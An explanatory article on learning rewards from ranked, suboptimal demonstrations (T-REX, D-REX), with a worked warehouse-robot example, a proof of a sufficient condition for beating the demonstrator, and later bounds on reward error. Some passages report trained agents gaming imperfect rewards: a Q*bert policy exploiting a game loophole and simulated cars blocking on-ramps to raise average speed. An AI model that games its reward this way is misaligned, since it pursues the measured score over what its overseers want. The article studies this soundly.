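# When rewards learned from ranked, suboptimal demonstrations can produce better-than-demonstrator behavior

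## The problem, the terms and a worked example

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine a skill by showing it examples. The main alternative is to write a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how good it is, and let the machine search for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Reward functions are hard to write, and a machine can exploit a small mistake in one. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) motivates demonstrations on the grounds that a human expert may find it easier or safer to show the task.

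Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, so it tends to reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behavior and then trains a policy to score well on that reward. Even flawed behavior can reveal its goal. For example, a clumsy pilot's flying can still make it fairly clear where the aircraft ought to go. If the inferred reward captures what the demonstrator was trying to do rather than what the demonstrator managed to do, the trained policy might do better than the demonstrator.

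Can a learner that has seen only suboptimal demonstrations infer a reward good enough that a policy trained on it outperforms the best demonstration? A demonstration is suboptimal if it falls short of the best that any policy could achieve in the same environment.

Early work did not aim to outperform the demonstrator. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behavior, which leaves nothing to improve on. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) allowed for an expert who tries and fails to be optimal, but they promised only a policy that performs about as well as the expert. Their method matches the expert's average behavior, which cannot by itself produce a better policy. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning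 from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and reported policies that beat all of the demonstrations on most of the tasks they tried.

At least one system had outperformed a suboptimal expert before T-REX. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, had a pilot fly the same helicopter stunts several times, inferred the flight path the pilot seemed to intend from the imperfect attempts, and built controllers that flew the stunts better than the pilot did. Their method inferred a path to follow rather than a reward from a ranking. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical starting point for inverse reinforcement learning.

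### The terms

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

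Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps into the future multiplied by γᵗ. The return of a policy is the expected value of that sum:

J(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, and the demonstrator is the person or, in many experiments, the partially trained program that produced it. T-REX uses only the recorded states, not the actions. When the reward depends only on states, they are enough to calculate a demonstration's return.

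The learner does not know the true reward, which is the one the demonstrator cares about. It has the demonstrations and a way to train a policy once it has chosen its own reward. Success depends on how the trained policy scores under the true reward, but the learner cannot compute that score.

Much of the theory assumes that the reward is linear. Each state has a short list of features φ(s), numbers that describe things a demonstrator might care about, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). Abbeel and Ng's driving example had features for the lane the car was in and for the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind. They require every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, so no single reward exceeds 1 in size. Limiting the weights this way doesn't rule out any ranking of policies, because doubling every weight doubles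 every return and keeps the policies in the same order.

Abbeel and Ng point out that a linear reward can represent any reward if there is a separate feature for every state and action. The features can also be the internal activations of a neural network. The linearity assumption does require the features to include whatever the demonstrator cares about.

The gain from linearity is that the weights come out of the expectation:

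J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·Φ

The vector Φ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature (Abbeel and Ng call these "feature expectations" and write the vector as μ). It reduces even a complicated policy to a few numbers, and two policies with the same feature counts have the same return whatever the weights are. Since each feature is at most 1 per step, each count lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

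### A warehouse robot

The following example and its calculations are illustrative and do not come from any source. A robot carries parcels around a warehouse. Each step has two features between 0 and 1. Delivering measures how much useful delivery the robot did, and colliding measures how hard it bumped into things. The true weights are w = (0.6, −0.4), so the demonstrator likes deliveries and dislikes collisions two thirds as strongly. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

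With that discount, each feature count can run from 0 to 10. Dividing a count by 10 gives a discounted average per step, which may be easier to read. For example, a robot with feature counts (1, 2) delivers at a tenth of its full rate and collides at a fifth of the worst possible rate. Real recordings have to stop somewhere, but by a bound in Abbeel and Ng, 66 steps are enough here to get each count to within 0.01, because later steps have almost no weight.

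The learner receives four demonstrations. The fourth has counts (3, 3), so its return is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. The other returns are calculated the same way.

| Behavior | Delivering | Colliding | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Demonstration 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Demonstration 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| *Average of the four* | 2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
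| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy P | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Policy Q | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Policy S | 3 | 6 | −0.6 |

The lower rows describe four policies the robot could follow. It can stand idle or follow P, Q or S. P is careful. Q delivers more than P but crashes much more, and S delivers less than Q and crashes more. The robot can also mix the four using a method Abbeel and Ng describe, in which it tosses a weighted coin once, before the first step, and follows the chosen policy until the end. The mixture's feature counts and return are then weighted averages of those of the policies in it. An even mixture of P and Q has counts (4.5, 3.5) and return 1.3, halfway between 1.6 and 1.0. The example assumes that the robot can achieve only mixtures of these four policies. In a real environment, the transition probabilities would determine the set of achievable feature counts, which would usually have many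 more corners.

Because a mixture's return is an average, no mixture can do better than the best policy in it. So P, with a return of 1.6, is the best policy available, and every demonstration falls well short of it. A policy's suboptimality gap is the best achievable return minus its own return. The gap is 1.0 for demonstration 4 and averages 1.4 across the four demonstrations. Kim and colleagues define the gap in the same way but multiply all visit frequencies by 1−γ, which would make demonstration 4's gap 0.1. Bounds from different papers can therefore differ by this factor.

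All four demonstrations are achievable. Demonstration 4 has the same counts as a robot that follows Q with probability 0.6 and stands idle otherwise.

### Better than the average, or better than the best

"Better than the demonstrator" can mean two things. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, say that a policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the highest return in the set. Both comparisons use the true reward.

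For the warehouse robot, the two thresholds are 0.2 for the average demonstration and 0.6 for the best one. A robot that follows P with probability λ and otherwise stands idle has a return of 1.6λ, so it beats the average demonstration when λ > 1/8 and the best one when λ > 3/8. At λ = 1/4 its return is 0.4, which is better than the demonstrator in the first sense but lower than the return from replaying demonstration 4.

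Experiments also show the difference between beating the average demonstration and beating the best one. The second 2019 paper introduced D-REX, which generates its own ranking by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a copy of the demonstrator. On the Atari game Beam Rider, the demonstrations averaged 1,524 points and the best scored 2,216. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to behave like the demonstrations, scored 1,778, above the average but below the best. D-REX scored 7,220.

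Whether the average or the best demonstration is the more informative threshold depends on where the demonstrations came from. If one demonstrator of steady ability produced them all, the average is a fair estimate of that ability, while the best is partly luck and tends to rise as the set grows. But in the T-REX experiments on Atari games, the demonstrations came from successive snapshots of a program during training. Their average mixes nearly useless early play with better late play, so a policy could beat it without playing well. On the racing game Enduro, the average was 39.8 and the best was 84. Beating the best demonstration is the harder test in either case, since the best is never below the average, and it is the test a practical user would care about, assuming the user can tell which demonstration is best.

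Both methods passed the harder test, beating the best demonstration, on most tasks. Brown and colleagues found that the T-REX policy did so in 7 of 8 Atari games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, while the demonstrations averaged 6,742 and the best scored 13,235. D-REX beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks across Atari games and simulated walking robots. In the ninth, Pong, it also scored below the demonstration average.

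These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance. For each D-REX task, Brown and colleagues trained three policies from different random starts and reported the one with the highest true score. The T-REX results also give the best of three. A learner that does not know the true reward could not make that choice. The game score is also only a stand-in for what a demonstrator wants. On Q\*bert, the D-REX policy scored 22,543.8 by exploiting a known loophole in the game, while the best demonstration scored 850. That counts as a very large success under the definitions above, but a human demonstrator might not have considered it one.

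### How wrong the learned reward can be

Beating the demonstrations is a different goal from recovering the true reward. Kim and colleagues note that the theory in the ranking-based work gives a sufficient condition for improvement but does not guarantee finding the rewards under which an optimal demonstrator's behavior would be optimal.

The warehouse robot shows how much the two goals can differ. Suppose the learner correctly infers that deliveries are good and gives them a weight of a, gives collisions a weight of −b, and then trains the best policy for those weights. P is then worth 4a − 2b, Q is worth 5a − 5b, and standing idle is worth 0. So P beats Q when b is more than a third of a, and beats idling when b is less than twice a. (S is never the best choice as long as the learner counts collisions as bad.) The true ratio of b to a is two thirds, which is inside that range. Any learned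 ratio between one third and two leads the robot to P and to the full return of 1.6, even though nearly all of those ratios are wrong.

A learner that underweights collisions, with a ratio below one third, chooses Q, whose true return of 1.0 still beats the best demonstration by 0.4. It would choose S, and do worse than every demonstration, only if it gave collisions a positive reward more than twice that of a delivery. If it instead overweights the harm of collisions by more than a factor of three, it chooses never to move, and the idle robot's return of 0 is below even the average demonstration.

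## A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

The warehouse robot found the best policy even with badly wrong weights, but that depended on which four policies were available. Brown and colleagues prove a more general result in the paper that introduced D-REX. A learned policy must beat the average demonstration if the demonstrator is bad enough relative to the learner's errors (Theorem 1).

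### The theorem

The learned reward is linear, R̂(s) = w·φ(s), and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. The true reward R* is the learned reward plus a correction:

R*(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s)

The reward error ε(s) is positive in states where the learned reward is too low and negative where it is too high. The true reward doesn't have to be linear in the features, because ε can include any part that the features don't capture.

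Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, π̂ the policy the learner ends up with, and J(D) the average return of the demonstrations, with every return calculated from the true reward. Then J(π̂) > J(D) whenever

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute reward error in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between π* and π̂ in any single feature count. Despite the notation, ε_Φ is not a reward error. The result also holds when the features depend on both state and action.

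### The proof

The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall below the optimum and then compares that shortfall with the demonstrator's.

Under the true reward, a policy's return has two parts. One is w·Φ(π), the return that the learned reward assigns to it. The other is the expected discounted sum of the reward errors it meets along the way, E[Σ γᵗ ε(sₜ)], written e(π) here. Subtracting the learned policy's return from the optimal one gives

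J(π*) − J(π̂) = w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)) + e(π*) − e(π̂)

Hölder's inequality bounds the first term. It implies that the dot product of two vectors is at most the sum of the absolute entries of one times the largest absolute entry of the other. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, and the largest absolute entry of Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂) is ε_Φ by definition, so the first term is at most ε_Φ. The proof needs the limit on the weights only in this step.

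The proof bounds e(π*) − e(π̂) by taking the worst case at every step, where the optimal policy collects sup ε, the highest error over all states, and the learned policy collects inf ε, the lowest. The discounted sum of a constant is 1/(1−γ) times that constant, by the same geometric sum that caps the feature counts, so the difference is at most (sup ε − inf ε)/(1−γ). Both sup ε and inf ε lie within ‖ε‖∞ of zero, so sup ε − inf ε is at most 2‖ε‖∞.

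Adding the two bounds gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ)

The learned policy beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's gap from the optimum is larger than the right side of the inequality, because the learned policy is then closer to the optimum.

The last line of the paper's proof misprints the condition as "ε_Φ − 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ)", with a minus sign instead of a plus. The lines before it add the two terms, and the theorem has a plus both times the paper states it. With a minus sign, a larger reward error would make the condition easier to satisfy, and a large enough error would imply that the learner beats an optimal demonstrator, which is impossible.

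### What the terms require

Multiplying both sides of the inequality by 1−γ puts it in per-step terms. If ε_Φ is zero, the condition requires the demonstrator's shortfall per step to be more than twice the largest reward error in any state. The four warehouse demonstrations have an average shortfall of 1.4, or 0.14 per step, so the learned reward has to be within 0.07 of the true one in every state.

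In the per-step version, a longer horizon can make the condition harder to satisfy. If the demonstrator is a little clumsy at every step, the gap grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), just like the error term, and the two effects cancel. But if the demonstrator makes one mistake that lowers the return by 1.4 and is otherwise perfect, the gap stays at 1.4 while the error term grows. A worst-case reward error of 0.04 contributes 0.8 to the right side when γ = 0.9, which is small enough, but 8 when γ = 0.99, which is too large.

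A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because the demonstrations enter it only through J(D), and lowering J(D) increases the left side without changing the right. If the warehouse learner had only demonstration 1, whose return is −0.2, the gap would be 1.8 and the learned reward could be wrong by up to 0.09 per state instead of 0.07. If the demonstrator is optimal, the gap is zero and the condition can't hold.

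This analysis treats the reward error as fixed. In practice, the learner infers its reward from the same demonstrations, and bad demonstrations may well reveal less about what the demonstrator wants. The theorem doesn't model that trade-off, so it gives no reason to seek out worse demonstrators.

The proof doesn't require J(D) to be an average, so any other number can replace it, including the return of the best demonstration. The right side stays the same, but the gap shrinks to J(π*) minus that return. For the warehouse robot, the gap falls from 1.4 to 1.0, and the tolerable reward error falls from 0.07 to 0.05. If the environment involves chance, a lucky demonstration can have a higher return than the optimal policy's expected return. The gap is then negative, and no policy can beat that demonstration in expectation.

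Brown and colleagues also note that the demonstrator and the learner must share a set of states, but their actions and transition probabilities can differ. A person could push a trolley around the warehouse, and a robot could learn from a record of where the trolley went and what it hit. The relevant gap is then between the person's performance and the best the robot could achieve. A robot faster than the person may have a lot of room to improve on the person's performance. If the robot is so slow that its best possible policy is worse than the person's, even a perfect reward won't let it outperform the demonstrations.

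### When the learner optimizes its reward exactly

The term ε_Φ is meant to measure how well the learner optimizes. Brown and colleagues comment that if the learner recovers the reward perfectly, reinforcement learning can make ε_Φ small. But ε_Φ is an awkward measure of training quality, because two equally good policies can have very different feature counts. And if the learned reward is somewhat wrong, even perfect training can produce a policy whose feature counts are far from those of π*.

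A short argument, which is not in the paper, removes ε_Φ. Suppose π̂ is exactly optimal for the learned reward. Then no policy has a higher w·Φ, including π*, so the term w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)) is zero or negative and can only help. Only the errors remain:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (sup ε − inf ε)/(1−γ)

The learned policy therefore beats the average demonstration if the gap is larger than the range of the reward error divided by 1−γ. If training stops short of the optimum for the learned reward by η, the gap must exceed that threshold plus η. Unlike ε_Φ, η is measured in the learned reward, so the learner may be able to estimate it. The argument doesn't use linearity or the limit on the weights, so it also covers a reward output directly by a neural network.

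This version makes it clear that a constant error does no harm, because the range of such an error is zero. If the learned reward is 0.3 too low in every state, every policy's return is too low by 3 (with γ = 0.9), and the order of the policies stays the same. In Theorem 1, the same error counts as 2 × 0.3/0.1 = 6.

A constant bonus per step doesn't change which policy is best if every run lasts equally long, but in a game that ends when the player dies, it rewards staying alive. To check whether D-REX had learned more than a survival bonus, Brown and colleagues also trained agents on a reward of +1 per step. D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

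Without further assumptions, the range bound cannot be improved. Consider a robot that chooses once between two aisles and then stays there forever. The true reward is +0.1 per step in the left aisle and −0.1 in the right. The learned reward is zero in the left aisle and slightly above zero in the right, so the robot goes right. The error has a range of just over 0.2, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is just over 2. The robot loses 2, because its return is −1 instead of +1. A demonstrator who picks an aisle by tossing a coin would do better, with an expected return of 0.

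### The bounds in the warehouse example

In the warehouse example the bounds are much too pessimistic. Suppose the learner infers weights of (0.7, −0.3) instead of the true (0.6, −0.4), so it overvalues deliveries and underestimates the harm of collisions by 0.1 each. The reward error ranges from zero in a state with neither to −0.2 in a state with a full delivery and the hardest possible collision, assuming such states exist. The learner still prefers P, the best policy, so ε_Φ is zero. But the error term is 2 × 0.2/0.1 = 4, far above the gap of 1.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner beats the demonstrator.

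With weights of (0.62, −0.38), the largest error is 0.04 and the bound is 0.8. The bound is below both the average gap of 1.4 and the best-demonstration gap of 1.0, so the theorem guarantees that the robot beats every demonstration.

| Learned weights | Policy chosen | True return | Theorem 1 bound | Range bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.62, −0.38) | P | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, −0.3) | P | 1.6 | 4 | 2 |
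| (0.8, −0.2) | Q | 1.0 | 11 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | Q | 1.0 | 19 | 8 |

Every robot in the table beats the best demonstration, which has a return of 0.6, even the last one, whose learned reward gives collisions no weight. Weights on the line from the true weights to (1, 0) differ from the true values by the same amount x on both features, with x reaching 0.4 at (1, 0). All of them lead to a policy that beats every demonstration. Theorem 1 guarantees an improvement on the average demonstration only for x below 0.035, which is less than a tenth of the line. The range bound doubles that limit to 0.07.

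The slack has two sources. One is ε_Φ, which accounts for 3 of the 11 points in the third row. P and Q differ by 1 in deliveries and by 3 in collisions, so ε_Φ is 3, which alone exceeds the demonstrator's gap. The theorem would therefore give no guarantee even for a learner with a perfect reward whose training stopped at Q, although Q's true return is only 0.6 below P's. The proof uses ε_Φ in place of the learned return of P minus that of Q, which under the weights (0.8, −0.2) is 2.8 − 3.0 = −0.2.

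The other source is the assumption that the optimal policy spends all its time in the state the learner most undervalues, and the learned policy spends all its time in the state the learner most overvalues. No warehouse policy comes close to this. With the weights (0.7, −0.3), the total error e(π) is −0.1 times the sum of the two feature counts, which gives 0 for standing idle, −0.6 for P, −1.0 for Q and −0.9 for S. These errors have a range of 1.0, half of what the range bound assumes. Because this is less than the gap of 1.4 for the average demonstration, it would guarantee an improvement on that demonstration. For the best demonstration, the gap is also 1.0, so the argument guarantees only a tie.

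A learner that knows how its environment works could do part of this calculation, because the achievable feature counts don't depend on the reward. It would still need a bound on the error in its weights.

So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, the learned policy is usually excellent even when the condition fails.

### What the theorem leaves open

A learner can't check whether the condition holds, because it doesn't know the true reward or an optimal policy. The gap depends on the true returns of the demonstrations and of an optimal policy. The reward error depends on the true reward in every state, including states that no demonstration visits, and ε_Φ depends on the feature counts of the optimal policy.

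The experiments in the D-REX paper don't bound ‖ε‖∞ either. Brown and colleagues compared the returns their learned rewards predicted with the true returns, including on some trajectories from agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator and played better. The two correlated fairly strongly on most tasks. This is encouraging, but the comparison used whole trajectories, with the predictions rescaled to the range of the true scores. Errors in individual states can cancel out over a trajectory, so a good correlation doesn't limit ‖ε‖∞. The theorem helps explain why D-REX can work, but nobody could have used it to predict that D-REX would succeed on Seaquest and fail on Pong.

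The theorem also doesn't depend on rankings. It applies equally to a reward that someone wrote by hand, guessed, or inferred from unranked demonstrations. Rankings matter only because they might reduce the reward error, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they do.

### Other ways to measure reward error

The largest error in any state is a crude measure of a learned reward's quality, and later work has looked for better ones. One problem is that it depends on the reward's scale. Weights of (0.3, −0.2) are exactly half the true weights and order all policies correctly, but the largest reward error is 0.3 and Theorem 1's error term is 6. Doubling the learned reward before applying the theorem removes the error here, but in general it isn't obvious which rescaling to use.

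*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) standardizes both rewards before comparing them, which removes differences due to scale or potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, for any function ψ. Over a whole run these additions cancel except for −ψ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The learned reward may therefore look completely different from the true one in individual states and still order every pair of policies correctly.

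They prove that if the learned reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, then switching to it loses at most U·(J_max − J_min)·d in true return. Here d is the distance between the standardized rewards, J_max and J_min are the true returns of the best and worst policies, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. This bounds the loss from switching from the optimal policy to the learned one, which gives a condition like Theorem 1's. The learner beats the demonstrations if the gap between J_max and their return, as a share of J_max − J_min, exceeds U·d. In the warehouse, returns run from −0.6 to 1.6, and the gap is 64% of that range on average and 45% for the best demonstration.

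Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When the distance is large, there are two policies that the learned reward ranks equally or in the wrong order, even though their true returns differ substantially. A small distance still isn't necessary for beating the demonstrator, because training need not produce either policy. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a standard version of their distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss from optimizing the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance.

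A second problem is that one state with a large error makes ‖ε‖∞ large, even if no policy visits that state often. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a simpler setting, in which a language model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its bounds instead use a weighted average of the squared error, which gives large errors more weight as a parameter β increases and approaches the square of the largest error in the limit.

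Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study another one-step problem, where the learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. They show that the loss depends on the average squared error after subtracting, in each context, the part of the error that all actions share. So constant errors remain harmless even when the constant differs between contexts. The result doesn't carry over directly to the warehouse, because a robot's actions determine which states it visits next. If the learned reward is too high near the loading dock, the robot may go there and stay.

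Kim and colleagues prove a similar-looking bound in the other direction. They consider all rewards under which each demonstrator's shortfall stays within a stated limit, and bound how far the true optimal policy can fall short when scored by one of these rewards. This shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. But a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so the shortfall under it is zero even though it gives the learner no guidance. The bound alone therefore doesn't imply that the learned policy beats any demonstrator. Kim and colleagues recognize the problem with constant rewards and add further rules for choosing among the rewards.

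The later result closest in purpose to Theorem 1 comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that a uniform limit on reward error is unrealistic, because in many practical cases a stand-in reward is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They assume only that the learned and true rewards have a correlation r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that some base policy visits. If the demonstrator is the base policy, their theorem becomes a guarantee of beating the demonstrator's average. With per-step returns, and with each gain in units of that reward's standard deviation under the demonstrator's behavior, it reads

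true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in learned reward − √((1−r²)·χ²))

χ² measures how much the new policy's distribution of time over states and actions differs from the demonstrator's. For example, χ² is 1 if the new policy spends all its time in situations that take up half of the demonstrator's time, and visits each of them twice as often. The learned reward then has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee a true improvement if the correlation is 0.9, and by more than 0.87 if it is 0.5.

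A learner that observes enough of the demonstrator's behavior can estimate the gain and χ², which is an advantage over Theorem 1, but estimating the correlation still requires some information about the true reward. The theorem also excludes any policy that does things the demonstrator never does, a serious restriction when the aim is to outperform a poor demonstrator. Laidlaw and colleagues note that improvement is hard to guarantee in general. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

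In their experiments, optimizing an imperfect reward without such a restriction made a reasonable base policy worse in all five environments. Most of the rewards were hand-designed rather than learned from data. In a traffic simulation, true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380 because the self-driving cars learned to raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps. With a penalty on χ² for straying from the base policy, true reward instead rose to −1,150. This is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength they tried, and picking the best strength requires knowing the true reward.

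## Why suboptimal demonstrations need a ranking or another assumption

Theorem 1 guarantees an improvement if the learned reward is accurate enough, but it doesn't explain how a learner could get an accurate reward from poor demonstrations. Suppose the learner has only unranked demonstrations and knows nothing about the kinds of mistakes the demonstrator makes. Suppose it also has enough of them to know the demonstrator's average feature counts exactly, which in the warehouse are (2, 2.5). The demonstrator's true return there is 0.2, and the learner still can't be certain of beating it.

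### Matching the demonstrator

A learner can match the demonstrator's feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng do. Under a linear reward, equal counts give equal returns. If the reward weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, the weight vector has length at most 1. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so when the count vectors differ by a vector of length ε, the returns differ by at most ε. The learner therefore performs about as well as the demonstrator without knowing the reward, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover it.

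But the bound works in both directions, so a policy within ε of the demonstrator's counts can't be more than ε worse or more than ε better than the demonstrator. The upper limit matters little when the demonstrator is excellent, but it is a problem when the demonstrator is poor.

The warehouse robot can match the average demonstration's counts by following Q with probability 0.3, following S with probability 1/6 and otherwise standing idle. Its expected delivering count is then 0.3 × 5 + 3/6 = 2, and its expected colliding count is 0.3 × 5 + 6/6 = 2.5. Its expected true return is 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.6/6 = 0.2, the same as the demonstrator's. Every other mixture that matches the counts, including those that use P, also returns 0.2.

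More data doesn't raise the limit. Abbeel and Ng prove that a certain number of recordings is enough for their method to come within a chosen distance of the expert's performance. With two features and γ = 0.9, their formula gives about 175,000 recordings for a policy that is, with 95% probability, at most 0.1 worse than the expert. The bound is conservative, and far fewer might be enough. But collecting them all would only make the learner match a return of 0.2 more closely.

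Abbeel and Ng's algorithm offers one way around the limit. It builds a list of policies before mixing them, and they suggest that the designer could test these policies and pick one. If the algorithm starts from the idle robot, its first guess at the reward has weights proportional to (2, 2.5), the direction from the idle robot's counts to the demonstrator's. That guess rewards collisions, and the best policy for it is Q. A designer who tested Q and chose it would get a robot with a true return of 1.0, better than every demonstration. However, the designer's judgment of which policy is better is information that the demonstrations didn't contain.

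### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Much of inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior is optimal. If the demonstrator is suboptimal, this search rules out the true reward, because some other policy scores higher under it.

A wrong reward can still lead to a good policy, as the warehouse robot showed earlier. But a reward that makes a suboptimal demonstrator optimal gives training no reason to improve on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's behavior is the only optimal behavior under that reward, exact training reproduces it. If other policies tie with the demonstrator's, training may pick any of them, and the reward does not favor the ones that are truly better.

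Kim and colleagues describe the rewards that make a demonstrator optimal as a normal cone, the set of directions in which no achievable behavior goes further than the demonstrator's. For a linear reward, these are directions in the space of feature counts. If the demonstrator's counts are at a corner of the achievable set, many directions qualify. If they are on a straight edge, only the direction perpendicular to the edge and pointing outward qualifies. If they are in the interior, only the zero reward makes the demonstrator optimal, because the robot could improve on any other reward by moving a little way in its direction.

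We can check by hand that the average warehouse demonstration is in the interior. Let a be the weight on delivering and b the weight on colliding, so the average demonstration is worth 2a + 2.5b. If it is optimal, it is worth at least as much as standing idle, so 2a + 2.5b ≥ 0; at least as much as Q, so 3a + 2.5b ≤ 0; and at least as much as S, so a + 3.5b ≤ 0. The idle and Q conditions together mean that a can't be positive. If a were negative, we could scale the weights so that a = −1. Then b would have to be at least 0.8 by the idle condition and at most 0.29 by the S condition, which is impossible. So a must be zero, and then the idle and Q conditions make b zero too.

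Under the zero reward every policy is optimal, so the trained robot's true return could be anything from −0.6 to 1.6. Demonstrations 2, 3 and 4 are also in the interior, so a learner given only one of them would face the same problem.

Demonstration 1 is on an edge, with counts of (1, 2) that are a third of the way from the idle robot to S. The only nonzero rewards that make it optimal have weights of (−2/3, 1/3) or a positive multiple of them, so they penalize deliveries and reward collisions. Under these weights, demonstration 1, the idle robot and S all score 0, while Q scores −1.67 and P scores −2. The learner would reject the two policies that are truly best. Its true return would be between 0 and −0.6, depending on how it broke the tie, compared with −0.2 for the demonstration.

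Practical methods rarely assume that demonstrations are exactly optimal. The widely used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning method assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to choose behavior with a higher return but sometimes chooses worse behavior. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues accept that this makes the method robust to occasional mistakes. But they argue that it still infers a reward that justifies the demonstrations, whereas the learner needs one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

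In the illustrative warehouse, suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks one of the four policies with probability proportional to e raised to the policy's return. The weights that best fit average counts of (2, 2.5) are then about (−0.33, 0.07), which again have the wrong sign on both features. The best policy under these weights is to stand idle, which has a true return of 0, worse than the demonstrator's average of 0.2. The weights are wrong because the model implies that the demonstrator does at least as well as picking one of the four policies at random, which would give a true return of 0.5.

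Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inference assuming random noise goes wrong when suboptimal actions are repeated. Kim and colleagues note that methods with this assumption tend to assign a high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often. They construct datasets on which their own method's error is as small as desired while the maximum entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount. They construct similar failures for ranking-based estimators, so a ranking doesn't automatically remove the problem.

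### A reward and its negative

Changing the sign of a reward changes the sign of every return, so a policy that beats the demonstrator under a reward R does worse than the demonstrator under −R by the same amount. If the learner can't tell whether the demonstrator cares about R or −R, no policy or mixture of policies is certain to improve on the demonstrator.

In the warehouse, negating the true reward gives weights (−0.6, 0.4). These are the weights of a saboteur who dislikes deliveries one and a half times as strongly as they like crashes. The four recordings could come from a clumsy courier with the true reward or a clumsy saboteur with its negative.

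| | Courier (0.6, −0.4) | Saboteur (−0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the average demonstration | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Best policy and its return | P, 1.6 | S, 0.6 |
| Demonstrator's suboptimality gap | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Gain from switching to P | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Gain from switching to S | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The saboteur's reward gives a smaller gap than the courier's, so a learner that assumed the demonstrator was fairly competent would choose it and train the robot to follow S.

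A short argument, not taken from any source, extends this to a learner that can't rule out any weights. A policy's guaranteed gain is its smallest improvement over the demonstrations across all the rewards the learner can't rule out. If a policy's feature counts differ from the demonstrator's, weights that point in the opposite direction from the difference make it worse than the demonstrator, so its guaranteed gain is negative. For P the difference is (2, −0.5), and the worst case is a reward that only penalizes deliveries, with weights (−1, 0), under which P is 2 worse than the average demonstration. A policy with exactly the demonstrator's counts has a guaranteed gain of zero. The learner can therefore be sure of not doing worse only by matching the demonstrator's counts, which also rules out doing better.

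Assigning probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If the learner gives the courier a probability of p and the saboteur 1 − p, the expected gain from P is 1.4 × (2p − 1). This is positive only if p is more than one half, so the learner still needs a reason to think the courier is more likely.

### What behavior alone can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior can't reveal a person's goals without an assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. Someone carrying parcels around a warehouse is probably not trying to sabotage the work and failing, but their behavior alone can't rule that out.

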